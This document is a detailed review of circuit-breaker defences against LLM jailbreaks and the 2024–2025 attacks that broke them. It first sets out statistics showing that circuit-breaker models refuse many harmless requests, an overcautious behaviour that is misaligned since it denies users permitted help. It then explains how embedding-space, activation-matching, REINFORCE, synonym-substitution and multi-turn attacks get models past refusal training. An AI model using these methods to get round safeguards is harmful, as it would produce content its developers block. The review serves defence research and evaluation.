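# Attacks on circuit breakers and other representation-based jailbreak defences

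## June 2024: how circuit breakers work and what was claimed for them

Circuit breakers are a family of defences that aim to stop large language models from producing harmful text. They alter the model's internal activations so that the process leading to a harmful answer is disrupted partway, whereas most other defences train the model to refuse harmful requests or filter its inputs and outputs. Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced circuit breakers in June 2024 in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. They reported that the method reduced the success of every attack tried, including attacks that set the model's input vectors directly instead of using words. Outside researchers soon got very different results from the same models, and the dispute over those results is largely about how to test a defence.

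### Jailbreaks and how researchers count them

Refusal training teaches chat models to decline harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content it was trained to refuse. People write some jailbreaks by hand, often as stories or role-play, and find others with automated search.

What an attacker can do depends on their access to the model. A black-box attacker can only send text and read the answer, while a white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute how each small change to the input would shift the output, or alter the model's internal state while it runs. A threat model specifies what the attacker knows, what they can change and what resources they have. A defence may work under one threat model and fail under another, so a success rate means little unless the threat model is given.

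Most tests of circuit breakers use a benchmark that Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, built to make such rates comparable. It has 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them in text alone, and it reserves 410 for final testing. Neither attacks nor defences may tune on those. The main measure is the attack success rate (ASR). Let y be the harmful behaviour, x₁ to x_N the inputs that an attack produces for it, and f(x) the model's answer. A judge model c, itself a language model, outputs 1 if the answer exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it does not. Then

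ASR = (1/N) · Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

so that 8 successes from 200 inputs make an ASR of 4%.

The ASR also depends on choices that the formula doesn't show. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the length of the answers could move the ASR by up to 30% under older counting methods, and they fixed the length at 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They also assumed that the model always picks the most likely next token, which gives one answer per input, so an input that would have succeeded on a third try counts as a failure. Phan, Zou and Dan Hendrycks worked on both HarmBench and circuit breakers, and the defence paper follows the benchmark closely.

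### Representation rerouting, step by step

Each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers for every token. This vector of activations is the token's representation at that layer. Representation engineering (RepE) means reading or changing a model's behaviour through these vectors. Circuit breakers are one application of RepE, and their main training method is representation rerouting (RR).

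RR needs two datasets. The circuit-breaker set contains harmful text. Zou and colleagues describe how they made it in the preprint version, *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Short Circuiting*. They prompted a language model without safety training to write harmful requests and answers in many categories, then removed samples that overlapped too much with HarmBench. The retain set contains text on which the model's behaviour should not change: ordinary conversations, prompts from a test for exaggerated refusal and, for models with refusal training, extra examples of refusals.

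It also needs two copies of the model. One stays frozen and serves as the reference. The other carries small trainable add-ons, known as LoRA adapters, which change what its layers compute while the original weights stay put. Both copies read the same text, and the training compares their representations. On harmful text the aim is to make the new representation r_new orthogonal to the original one, r_orig, meaning at a right angle to it. The rerouting loss, which training tries to make small, is

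L_s = ReLU(cosine(r_orig, r_new))

The cosine is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at a right angle and −1 when they point in opposite directions. ReLU replaces any negative number with zero.

Two dimensions are enough to see the effect. Suppose the frozen copy represents a piece of harmful text as (1, 0).

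- The trained copy gives (0.6, 0.8). The cosine is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, so the loss is 0.6 and training turns the vector further away.
- The trained copy gives (0, 1). The cosine is 0, the loss is 0, and training leaves the vector alone.
- The trained copy gives (−0.6, 0.8). The cosine is −0.6, which ReLU turns into a loss of 0.

Without ReLU, training would continue until the vector pointed in the direction of (−1, 0), the exact opposite of the original. Vector length doesn't affect the loss, since (3, 4) has the same cosine with (1, 0) as (0.6, 0.8) does. Even so, the paper reports that the vectors often grew dramatically longer once a circuit breaker had activated.

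On the retain set the training does the opposite job and holds the two copies together. The retain loss is the ordinary straight-line (L2) distance between the vectors:

L_r = ‖r_orig − r_new‖₂

If the shift from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8) had happened on a harmless text, this loss would have been √(0.4² + 0.8²), or about 0.89. The representation of a harmless text therefore has to keep both its direction and its length, while that of a harmful text may end up anywhere at a right angle to where it started.

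The total loss is c_s·L_s + c_r·L_r, where L_s is the rerouting loss and L_r is the retention loss. The weights change during training. At step t of T, c_s = α(1 − t/2T) and c_r = α·t/2T, where α is a constant. These formulas follow the conference version; the preprint swaps them, which contradicts the description in its own appendix. For Meta's Llama-3-8B, α is 10, so the rerouting weight falls from 10 to 5 while the retention weight rises from 0 to 5. Training therefore focuses first on disrupting the harmful process, then puts increasing weight on preserving other behaviour. A run applies the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20 and takes 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one data-centre processor.

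A model with refusal training moves towards refusing when it reads a harmful request. Training text that includes the request would therefore fail to trigger the harmful process that training is supposed to reroute, and might damage the refusal mechanism. To avoid this, Zou and colleagues delete the harmful requests and keep the harmful answers. With no request to set off a refusal, the frozen copy's activations are closer to those of a model that has already been jailbroken. On Llama-3-8B, adding harmful answers without their requests lowered the average ASR over six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%. Leaving the refusal examples out of the retain set lowered it further, to 0.6%, but made the model less capable.

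### The argument: target the process, not the attack

Zou and colleagues criticise two existing methods. Refusal training shapes a model's outputs but leaves in place the internal states that lead to harmful text, so anyone who gets past the refusal can still exploit them. Adversarial training, which trains a model on examples of attacks, fixes the weaknesses those examples reveal but often fails against new attacks, which attackers can always invent.

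Attackers' methods vary, but the harmful outputs they want hardly change. The authors hold that the representation behind a harmful output is "independent of any attack capable of eliciting it". If so, a developer need not foresee the attacks. Covering the harmful outputs, which the authors regard as a well-defined set, should stop unseen attacks as well as familiar ones. The authors add that a model writes a harmful answer token by token, so the attacker must keep control at every step, and each step gives the defence another chance to interrupt.

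The whole argument depends on the independence premise, which is an empirical claim. Some of the paper's evidence supports it. When the defended Llama model was given the harmful opening of an answer, its representations diverged from the original model's from layer 10 onward, before it had generated any tokens. In a test on the Mistral model with a disguised key word, the representations also diverged, but only after generation had begun.

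Another experiment tested how well the protection transfers between kinds of harm, by training a separate model on each of six categories of harmful data. The model trained only on cybercrime had an attack success rate (ASR) of 4.4% on cybercrime requests and 80.1% on misinformation requests. Broader categories transferred better, and the model trained on general harm had an ASR of 15.8% on misinformation. The protection can therefore extend to attacks that were not used in training, but still transfer poorly to new kinds of harm. The experiment does not rule out an attack that exploits the same weakness by leading a model to harmful text through unfamiliar representations.

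### The reported results

The main tests used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2, two small models with public weights. HarmBench's judge model scored the answers, and the authors checked its scores by hand. They used fixed attack prompts from the validation set to help choose the training settings, but did not train the models on any specific attack.

The attacks require widely different levels of access to the model. PAIR uses a second language model to write and revise persuasive prompts, and TAP-T reuses prompts from a similar search. GCG uses the model's gradients to find a string of tokens to add to the request. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the start of the model's answer and lets the model continue. An embedding-space attack optimises continuous input vectors instead of choosing real words. The RepE attack adds a vector to the outputs of the model's layers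 to steer the model away from refusal.

| ASR in % (MT-Bench: score out of 10) | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B + RR | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B + RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12.4 | 1.2 | 57.8 | 4.9 |
| PAIR | 18.7 | 7.5 | 69.5 | 23.3 |
| TAP-T | 17.4 | 2.1 | 85.8 | 17.5 |
| GCG | 44.5 | 2.5 | 88.7 | 11.2 |
| Prefilling | 84.9 | 3.3 | 95.0 | 4.9 |
| Embedding-space attack | 80.4 | 9.6 | 92.1 | 15.7 |
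| RepE attack | 91.2 | 8.7 | 73.7 | 6.2 |
| Average of all ten settings | 38.1 | 3.8 | 76.7 | 9.8 |
| MT-Bench (capability) | 8.05 | 8.00 | 7.60 | 7.53 |

The prefilling results support the argument best. Prefilling skips the point at which the model would refuse, which is why it worked on 84.9% of requests against the original Llama model. RR reduced that to 3.3%, but the authors used one generic style of opening for every request and acknowledge that openings written for the particular request can work better.

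The comparison with adversarial training also favours RR. An existing version of Mistral-7B, trained specifically against GCG, had a lower ASR than RR on that attack (7.8% against 11.2%), but TAP-T succeeded against it 68.7% of the time. It also scored only 6.00 on MT-Bench, a test of how well a model follows instructions, whereas RR lowered Mistral-7B's score by less than a tenth of a point. RR did make the models somewhat more prone to over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, which was later disputed separately.

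The averages include the setting with no attack and some attacks that barely worked on the undefended Llama model, but a determined attacker would use whichever method worked best. The best methods succeeded 9.6% of the time on Llama and 23.3% on Mistral. On Mistral, PAIR, which can only send text, did better than the embedding-space attack, which can use any input vectors, including those of real words. A well-run embedding-space attack should therefore have scored higher than PAIR. Its lower score of 15.7% suggests that the search was weak, so it is unclear how much of that figure reflects the strength of the defence.

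Zou and colleagues also tested RR on a model that accepts images, where it reduced the success of optimised adversarial images by 84%. In a test on an AI agent, RR reduced harmful actions by 83% when the attacker forced the agent to begin by calling a chosen software tool.

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* also reports results for Cygnet, a version of Llama-3-8B trained further with circuit breakers and other methods of controlling representations. Cygnet scored 8.21 on MT-Bench, above the original model. No attempts succeeded in nine of the ten settings, and the embedding-space attack succeeded 7.9% of the time. The paper describes the overall reduction as roughly two orders of magnitude, but the average success rates, 38.1% for the original and 0.8% for Cygnet, give a factor of about 48. Gray Swan, the company where several of the researchers did this work, presents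 the model as a demonstration in *Embrace the Future of Secure AI with Cygnet* and offers it free through a chat interface. Outsiders can use the interface to try text jailbreaks, but not to repeat the embedding test.

### Harmfulness probes and the authors' own limits

If harmful text leaves a recognisable trace in a model's representations, a developer could watch for that trace without changing the model. Zou and colleagues tried this with harmfulness probes, small classifiers that read the representation of each token in the answer. They trained the probes on the same harmful and harmless data as RR. If a probe flags any token, the system stops the answer and substitutes a refusal. To compare the two methods fairly, the researchers set the threshold so that probes and RR would block about the same share of harmless requests, 6.2% for Llama.

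Over five settings on Llama, the average ASR was 32.6% with no added defence, 9.0% with a linear probe, 6.8% with a small neural network as the probe, and 3.1% with RR. On Mistral the neural probe came closer to RR, at 14.3% against RR's 11.2%, and did slightly better than RR against the embedding-space attack. But the attacker did not know about the probe, and GCG and the embedding-space attack optimised against the language model alone. RR is built into the model, so the same optimisation automatically targeted it. An adaptive attack, one designed or tuned against the particular defence, would try to fool the probe and the model together. The paper states that the probes faced a weaker adversary and leaves stronger tests to later work.

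"Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers" also limits its claims for RR. The method targets content that a model should never produce, and doesn't defend against attacks with other aims, such as making an image classifier choose the wrong label. The claim of a dramatic gain in robustness is limited to single-turn conversations, in which the attacker sends one message and gets one answer. The paper calls the embedding-space attack "an unrealistically strong threat model". That is fair for a chatbot that accepts only text, but anyone who downloads Llama-3-8B can feed it whatever vectors they like. The paper also uses this attack to argue for the method, treating embedding and representation attacks as "proxies for worst-case assumptions about attacker capabilities". They are informative as proxies only if they run at close to full strength.

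## July 2024: the embedding attack that always succeeded, and other early tests

In July 2024 Leo Schwinn and Simon Geisler ran a modified embedding-space attack on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B with RR and got a harmful answer to every request. Zou and colleagues had reported success rates of 15.7% for Mistral and 9.6% for Llama. Earlier that month, the research group Confirm Labs had published tests of the Llama model that used ordinary text and also measured how often it refused harmless requests.

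### How an embedding-space attack works

A language model splits its input into tokens and looks each one up in the embedding matrix, a table that holds one vector per token. Every later step works on vectors, and the layers accept any vector of the right length, including vectors that match no token in the table.

A text attack such as GCG can only pick entries from the table, so it searches by swapping tokens. An embedding-space attack bypasses the table. The attacker places a block of free vectors after the request (20 in the version Zou and colleagues used) and adjusts their values directly, without changing the model's weights.

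The search needs something to aim at, and the usual choice is an affirmative target: a fixed compliant opening for the answer. Let x be the request, e the free vectors and y₁ to y_m the tokens of the opening. The attacker tries to make this loss small:

L(e) = −(1/m) · Σ log p(yᵢ | x, e, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

The loss is about 4.6 if the model gives every token of the opening a probability of 1%, and about 0.01 if it gives each one 99%. In each round, the attacker computes the loss, works out how a small change to each number in e would affect it, and moves the vectors in the direction that lowers it. The attacker then lets the model continue past the opening, and a judge model scores the continuation. The search optimises only for the opening, not the harmful content, so the attack can still fail if the model produces the opening and then breaks off or writes nonsense.

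Only someone who holds the weights can run this attack, and Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) developed it for that setting in *Soft Prompt Threats*. On ordinary models it took a little over a second per request on average, against about 22 minutes for GCG. Someone with the weights can also train the model to stop refusing. On Llama 2, 50 steps of this training gave an ASR of 88.8% on unseen requests. A single block of vectors optimised over many requests at once matched that after 9 steps and reached 91.6% after 20.

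The vectors don't convert easily into words, and replacing each one with the nearest real token produced no effective attack. Schwinn and colleagues got text attacks indirectly, by putting Llama 2 under an embedding-space attack and asking it to write 200 jailbreaks for each request. These had an ASR of 43.6%, whereas the unattacked model generally declined to write any. They did this only with Llama 2, so the result isn't evidence about text attacks on circuit breakers.

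### Why 9.6% looked too low

Researchers who attack image classifiers usually limit themselves to changes too small for a person to notice. The embedding-space attack puts no limit on how far the vectors can move. Schwinn and Geisler pointed out that unconstrained continuous attacks had reached 100% success in other domains. In the February 2024 version of *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn and colleagues reported similar results for language models, with 100% success on every model tested except Vicuna, where attacks with a single free vector reached 99.4%.

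An ASR of 9.6% therefore had two possible explanations. Either RR had achieved something no earlier defence had, or the search had got stuck.

### The three changes

Schwinn and Geisler first replaced the optimiser. Ordinary gradient descent moves each number in proportion to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that number. Signed gradient descent uses only the direction:

- ordinary: e ← e − α · ∇L
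- signed: e ← e − α · sign(∇L)

Here α is the learning rate. Suppose one number has a steady gradient of 0.01 and α is 0.001. Ordinary descent moves it by 0.00001 per step, or 0.005 over 500 steps. Signed descent moves it by 0.001 per step, or 0.5 over 500 steps. When gradients are small, ordinary descent barely leaves its starting point unless α is well chosen, and Schwinn and Geisler observed that the original attack was very sensitive to α. Zou and colleagues had run ordinary descent for 500 steps, with α at 0.0001 for Mistral and 0.001 for Llama. They cite *Soft Prompt Threats* as the source of the attack, and that paper's first version had already compared several optimisers and found signed steps the most stable.

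The second change was to start the search from a meaningful English text, which Schwinn and Geisler used in place of the original row of identical tokens. *Soft Prompt Threats* reports that with circuit breakers, when the search started from one repeated character, the model often repeated that character in its answer. Such an answer is useless to an attacker even if it opens as planned. Starting from a meaningful text led to better answers, and Schwinn and colleagues kept the first one they tried.

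The third change was to generate 20 responses to each request, instead of the original test's one, and count the attack as successful if any of them was harmful. Zou and colleagues had noticed that responses sometimes became less coherent if the search continued after the jailbreak had worked, so they stopped it once the loss fell below a threshold. With only one response, stopping at the wrong time can make a successful attack count as a failure. The final version of *Soft Prompt Threats* takes the 20 responses from evenly spaced points in the search, so the result doesn't depend on choosing the right moment to stop.

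| ASR in % | Mistral-7B + RR | Llama-3-8B + RR |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack | 15.7 | 9.6 |
| Signed gradients and new starting text | 57.2 | 51.7 |
| The same, with 20 responses per request | 100 | 100 |

The middle row is the fairest comparison with the June results, because it still counts one answer per request. The ASR rose by a factor of 3.6 on Mistral and 5.4 on Llama, although Schwinn and Geisler did not tune the attack's settings. This confirms that the original search was weak. The figures don't separate the effect of the optimiser from that of the starting text.

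### How much the 100% can bear

The rise from about 55% to 100% comes mostly from how successes are counted. If every response had an independent 20% chance of being harmful, at least one of 20 would be harmful 98.8% of the time. The counting rule has a similar effect without circuit breakers. In the first version of *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn and colleagues scored 68.5% when they judged each attack at the first point where the target opening appeared, and 100% when they counted any success during the search. The any-of-20 rule is reasonable for this threat model, since someone running the model at home can generate 20 answers and keep the best. But 100% under that rule is not comparable to 9.6% under the stricter one.

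Giving the attacker 20 chances per request also increases the chance that the judge model will wrongly label a harmless answer as harmful. If it mislabels 1% of harmless answers and these errors are independent, a request with 20 harmless answers would count as a successful attack with probability 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

Schwinn and Geisler checked some of the judge's verdicts by hand and found one false positive in 20 and three false negatives in 20. Most of the errors were false negatives, so a large overcount looks unlikely. However, a sample of 20 can't establish a false-positive rate as low as 1%, and at 5% the same formula gives 64%. Judge errors could have raised a rate somewhat below 100% to 100%, but they can't explain much of the rise to 57.2% and 51.7%, which involved one answer per request.

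An outside replication by Nafis at Syracuse University, the undated and unpublished *Accumulating attacks against circuit breaker*, supports these results. The original attack on Mistral with RR had a success rate of 18.3%, close to the published 15.7%, and the stronger attack had 52.8%. Nafis generated 20 responses per request for the stronger attack but doesn't state whether one harmful response counted as success, so the 52.8% may be comparable to either of the last two rows of the table. In manual checks, the judge was wrong on 3 of 50 answers from the original attack and 40 of 250 from the stronger one. Nafis doesn't say whether the judge overcounted or undercounted harmful answers.

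In the final version of *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn and colleagues again reached an ASR of 100% on both circuit-breaker models when they optimised separate vectors for each request. They then optimised one block of vectors on half of the HarmBench requests they used and tried it on the other half, where it had an ASR of 97.5% on Mistral and 96.25% on Llama. An attacker could therefore do the search once and reuse the vectors on new requests. In these tests, they supplied the affirmative opening and let the model write 100 tokens after it, whereas HarmBench's standard length is 512. The opening alone can't explain the result, because the prefilling attack in June also supplied one, but without optimised vectors, and succeeded 3.3% of the time on Llama.

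The attack also reached 100% on Vicuna, Mistral and Llama 2 without circuit breakers. Because every model failed, the test can refute a claim of near-immunity but can't show which model is harder to attack. RR may well have made the attack harder, since Schwinn and colleagues allowed 2,000 steps for the circuit-breaker models and 200 for the others, but they don't report how many steps the attack needed on each model. They also didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct, so some may be of little practical use.

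### The Confirm Labs tests: other openings and internal activations

Confirm Labs published its tests on 12 July, within days of Gray Swan releasing the models. It asked whether RR had become specialised to one kind of attack, because the optimised attacks in the June evaluation all pushed the model to begin its response in a similar, compliant way.

The first test kept that method but changed the affirmative target. The researchers tried several openings for a single harmful request, and the fourth worked. It began with the first item of the answer, without a phrase of agreement. They called this a moderate vulnerability.

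*FLRT* (Thompson and Sklar, 2024), a paper from the same group, explains why the choice of opening matters so much. For one harmful request, the undefended Llama-3-8B gave one common opening word a probability of about 4 in a million, and another about 8 in a thousand trillion. Forcing the second word takes far more searching for the same gain. The attack can also fail with a loss near zero, because a well-trained model sometimes produces the compliant opening and then returns to refusing.

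Their own method gives the search a richer target. It runs as follows:

1. Make a copy of the model and train it on 2,500 harmful answers until it no longer refuses. Only the layers up to the fourth change.
2. Let this copy write the beginning of an answer to the harmful request.
3. Search for a text prompt that makes the original model's activations match the copy's while both read that answer.

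For an answer of K tokens, the third step minimises

L_D = (1/K) · Σ ‖X_victim − X_toxic‖²

where X_victim and X_toxic are the two models' activations at layer 20 for each token. The full objective also forces the first few tokens and penalises prompts that read like gibberish, which a simple filter could catch. The copy serves only to guide the search. The finished attack is a piece of text, and the model that receives it is unmodified.

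The attack targets a layer where RR applies its rerouting loss, layer 20, by searching for text that produces a compliant model's activations there. If the June argument were right, such text should be very hard to find. Confirm Labs reported that the attack easily broke the circuit-breaker model, even when the prompts had to be fluent, but gave no success rate over a set of requests. Thompson and Sklar add only that circuit breakers had not proved robust in "initial experiments". Their 93.5% success rate for Llama-3-8B, on an older set of 520 harmful requests, is for the model without circuit breakers.

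Readers objected to the evidence for the first test. One argued that the researchers had tuned the opening on one example and evaluated it on the same one, so the result was weak evidence about the method in general. A person or a second model also has to write a plausible opening for each request, and this reader thought developers could easily train against such openings. The researchers replied that they had used the word "moderate" because they had found a working opening so easily. They doubted that training would solve the problem, because there are many possible openings and they had seen no model that came close to covering them.

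Part of this disagreement was about what a defence is for. The commenter wanted to know how much harder RR makes an attack, and would have considered a fourfold increase in GCG runs per success a very strong result, but nobody had measured the increase. Another participant replied that a single working attack is fair evidence against a robustness method, because robustness concerns the worst case. Such an attack does count against a claim that almost nothing gets through. But the commenter's question is more useful to a developer choosing between imperfect defences, and it can't be answered from either July re-test.

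### Refusing harmless requests

The last Confirm Labs test measured how often the defence made a model refuse harmless requests. Zou and colleagues had tested this on 500 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and found that RR raised Llama's refusal rate from 2.2% to 6.2%. Confirm Labs used OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests written to sound harmful, and found a rise from 4% to 38.5%. When a reader asked about the discrepancy, Confirm Labs also ran 200 WildChat requests and tested several commercial models on both sets.

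| Harmless requests refused, in % | WildChat | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.5 | 4 |
| Llama-3-8B + RR | 9 | 38.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.5 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o | 2.5 | 1.5 |

On WildChat the increase was 3.5 percentage points, close to the 4 points in the original paper, so the two groups agree where they measured the same thing and differ only in the requests they chose. After reading the WildChat refusals, the Confirm Labs researchers concluded that most had little to do with harm. For example, the Claude models declined to write stories about copyrighted characters or asked for clarification, and the automatic grader counted some of that as refusal. WildChat therefore gives a fair idea of how often an ordinary user would notice RR, while OR-Bench tests the borderline requests that a safety method is most likely to refuse by mistake.

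The researchers suspected that RR had made the model react to alarming words instead of the request as a whole. For example, the model refused a request for help getting Covid treatment after they added a phrase about not breaking the law. Another participant thought this explained only some of the refusals, because the model also refused harmful requests without obvious keywords and harmful requests translated into French.

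Nafis also ran 500 OR-Bench requests. The write-up labels its chart as refusal rates, but the numbers make sense only as the share of requests answered. On that reading, refusals rose from 3.2% to 46.4% on Llama and from 0.6% to 55.2% on Mistral.

One reader asked whether it is a flaw to refuse a request that sounds suspicious. The researchers answered that developers may choose how much their models refuse, but that this choice changes how the attack results should be read. The easiest way to block more harmful requests is to refuse more requests of every kind. Some of RR's apparent gain in robustness may therefore come from the model being more cautious, and the June paper's WildChat test was poorly suited to detecting that. The researchers still called circuit breakers a major step forward and thought they generalised better than most defences they had seen.

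### No published reply

Zou and colleagues do not appear to have published a response to either re-test. The final version of their paper, presented at the NeurIPS conference on 13 December 2024, still gives the original figures for the embedding-space attack and does not cite Schwinn and Geisler. It describes the attack as unrealistically strong, but that remark was already in the preprint of 12 July, before Schwinn and Geisler's results appeared, so it is not a response to them.

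## 2025: attacks through ordinary text, in one prompt or over several turns

The attacks published in 2025 reach the model as ordinary text that anyone could type. This makes them harder for a company with a text-only chatbot to dismiss than the embedding attack of July 2024, which it could reasonably treat as irrelevant to its product.

Two of them, REINFORCE and LatentBreak, still need the model's weights while they search for that text, so keeping the weights secret gives some protection. A company that runs a publicly released model doesn't have this protection, because an attacker can search on a private copy and paste the result into the company's chat window. Crescendo, which spreads a request over several messages, doesn't need the weights.

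### REINFORCE: rewarding harm instead of a fixed opening

GCG and the embedding attack both try to make one compliant opening likely. In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues argue that this is the wrong objective. In their example, GCG found a prompt that gave the target opening a probability above 60% on Google's Gemma 1.1 7B, but the model then finished the answer harmlessly. Simon Geisler also co-wrote the July re-test.

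The usual attack looks for the prompt x that maximises the probability of a fixed opening:

max over x of P(y_target | x)

Their replacement maximises the expected harmfulness of whatever the model would actually write:

max over x of E[R(y)], with y drawn from P(y | x)

Here R(y) is a score between 0 and 1 from a judge model. If the judge is well calibrated, the expectation is the probability that the prompt yields a harmful answer.

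The two objectives can rank prompts in opposite orders. Suppose prompt A produces the target opening 60% of the time, but the model continues harmfully in only a tenth of those cases and never writes anything harmful otherwise, so 6% of its answers are harmful. Prompt B produces that opening only 1% of the time, but 40% of its answers are harmful. The fixed-opening objective ranks A higher, while the new one ranks B higher.

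Geisler and colleagues call the fixed-opening objective inconsistent, a term they take from a 2020 paper by Tramèr and colleagues on adaptive attacks. An objective is consistent if a better score always means a stronger attack. With an inconsistent objective, even a perfect search can fail, and the tester may mistake that failure for robustness. This is a particular danger with circuit breakers, because they may interrupt an answer only after its opening.

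Nobody can compute the expectation exactly, because a model has far too many possible answers. REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning method from 1992, estimates how to improve it from a few samples. Added to GCG, each round goes as follows:

1. Collect up to four answers: a "seed" answer supplied in advance, the model's most likely answer to the current prompt, one random answer, and the most likely harmful answer found so far.
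2. Let the judge score each answer, and give each a weight equal to its score minus the average score of the others.
3. Use the model's gradients to propose 512 new prompts, each with one token changed.
4. Keep the prompt that does most to raise the probability of answers with positive weights and lower that of answers with negative weights.

If the four scores are 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the first answer gets a weight of 0.8 and the others about −0.27 each, leaving aside a small constant that stabilises the search. The attack therefore optimises for any harmful answer that the model turns out to produce. Geisler and colleagues acknowledge that the loss used in practice is not strictly consistent either, because there are so few samples and the weights shift whenever the other answers change. They claim consistency only in the limit of many samples.

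They ran the attack on 200 HarmBench requests, using a suffix of 20 tokens and counting one answer per request.

| ASR in % | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B + RR |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed opening, standard | 35 | 2 |
| Fixed opening, tailored to the model | 70 | 14 |
| REINFORCE, standard opening as seed | 73 | 23 |
| REINFORCE, tailored opening as seed | 81 | 48 |
| REINFORCE, earlier harmful answer as seed | – | 50 (subset of requests) |

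The first row is close to the 2.5% that the June paper reported for GCG, so the two groups agree on how well this older attack works.

The paper's abstract describes the gain as 2% to 50%, but those figures cover different sets of requests. The like-for-like rise is from 2% to 23%. The 50% test used as its seed a harmful answer that an earlier attack had extracted from the undefended Llama, so it could include only requests for which such an answer existed. These are presumably the easier ones.

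The headline still seems about right, because the paper doesn't mark the 48% in the fourth row as coming from a subset. The seeds for that result came from AdvPrefix, an automated method for finding openings that a particular model is likely to produce and to continue harmfully. The table is also relevant to the July argument over whether Confirm Labs' alternative opening was a fluke. Tailored openings are a real weakness, since they raised the ASR from 2% to 14% on their own, but combining them with the new objective raised it to 48%.

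The 48% figure could overstate the practical danger for several reasons. The same HarmBench judge guided the search and scored the final answers, so the search may have favoured answers that the judge wrongly marked as harmful, though Geisler and colleagues saw no systematic problem in a random sample of outputs. They also report that the circuit-breaker model often began to stutter late in its answers, so some answers that counted as harmful may have been of limited use. The attack is also slow. On the undefended Llama, a step took between 2.6 and 13.2 seconds, against 1.3 for ordinary GCG, so 500 steps take roughly 22 to 110 minutes per request instead of 11.

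Other choices suggest that the results underestimate the attack. Geisler and colleagues didn't tune its settings to the defence, made one attempt per request and scored only the model's most likely answer. RR still gave some protection. With tailored seeds, the attack failed on 52% of requests against the defended model and on 19% against the original.

### LatentBreak: changing a few words

GCG and REINFORCE produce prompts that end in gibberish. *LatentBreak* (Mura, Piras and colleagues, 2025) introduces an attack that keeps the request readable. It replaces words with near-synonyms, which it chooses using the model's own representations.

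The attack first averages the representations of 128 harmless prompts at one layer, giving a central point μ. It then goes through the harmful request word by word. For each word a second language model suggests up to 20 substitutes, and the attack computes the distance

d = ‖z(p′) − μ‖₂

where z(p′) is the representation of the altered prompt. It accepts a substitute only if d falls and another check by a language model finds that the request still means the same. After each pass through the words it tests whether the model now answers, and it stops after 30 passes at most. No opening is forced at any point.

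On 159 HarmBench requests, LatentBreak had an ASR of 5.7% on Llama-3-8B with RR and 23.9% on Mistral-7B with RR. Mura and colleagues report that every other white-box attack they tried on these two models stayed below 2%. One of those attacks, which combines a long template with an optimised suffix, succeeded on 91.2% of requests against Llama without RR and on none with it.

However, 5.7% is only nine requests. The attack succeeded on 28.3% of requests against the undefended Llama, so RR cut successes by about four-fifths. The same comparison can't be made for Mistral, because Mura and colleagues tested version 0.1 of the undefended model, whereas Zou and colleagues had built the defended one on version 2. The results for both defended models are also close to what PAIR achieved in June 2024 (7.5% and 23.3%), and PAIR doesn't need access to the weights.

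LatentBreak adds stealth. Mura and colleagues put a filter in front of the models that measures perplexity, or how hard text is for a language model to predict. The filter rejects a prompt if the perplexity of any run of ten tokens is too high, with the threshold set to wrongly reject 0.5% of harmless prompts. It reduced GCG's success rate to zero on all 13 models in the study. LatentBreak's success rate fell only to 5.0% on the defended Llama and 18.2% on the defended Mistral. Its prompts were about a fifth longer than the original requests. The REINFORCE attack uses the same kind of suffix as GCG, so the filter would probably stop it too, but Mura and colleagues didn't test that.

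LatentBreak often failed against RR, possibly because it steers the representation of the request, while RR's training focuses on harmful answers. A request can look harmless at one layer and still lead to an answer that triggers the circuit breaker.

### Crescendo: reaching the answer by degrees

A multi-turn jailbreak spreads the request over several messages, each of which looks harmless. In Crescendo, which Russinovich and colleagues introduced in 2024, the attacker opens with an innocent question on a related subject. In each later message, the attacker refers back to the model's replies and asks for a little more, until the model has written something it would have refused if asked directly.

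Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, tested Crescendo on Llama-3-8B with and without RR. They ran 20 automated attacks on each model for each of ten harmful objectives. One language model wrote the messages and another judged whether the attack had worked. Each attack could last up to ten turns and could go back to try a different message up to ten times. The ASR was 64.2% on the original model and 54.2% on the circuit-breaker model. They compared this with the 3.8% average in the June paper, and noted that Li and colleagues had already bypassed circuit breakers in 2024 with multi-turn jailbreaks written by people.

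Success rates on the defended model ranged from 7.1% to 94.4%, depending on the objective. RR cut the rate for one weapons-related objective from 55.6% to 7.1%, but the rate for another rose from 52.9% to 62.5%. These numbers are rough. With 20 trials, every rate should be a multiple of 5%, and 7.1% looks like 1 success in 14, so the count seems to omit some trials. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that the scoring model's output didn't always match their definition of success.

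Even with 200 usable trials per model, the ten-point gap would be only about twice its standard error. RR probably helped a little, since the success rate fell on nine of the ten objectives. But it reduced successful attacks by only about a sixth, compared with an average of nine-tenths in the June tests.

*D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result for circuit breakers, which cut the average success of five multi-turn attacks on Llama-3-8B from 45.6% to 17.0%. The paper's own defence rewrites a model's answers to mislead the judge that guides the attacker, and combining it with circuit breakers worked better than either defence alone. Bullwinkel and colleagues' description of circuit breakers as "generally ineffective against multi-turn attacks" is therefore too strong as a general claim, though it fits their own Crescendo results.

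### What the conversation does to the representations

Bullwinkel and colleagues then looked for the reason by carrying out five successful Crescendo attacks by hand on the circuit-breaker model and studying how it represented the final, harmful answer.

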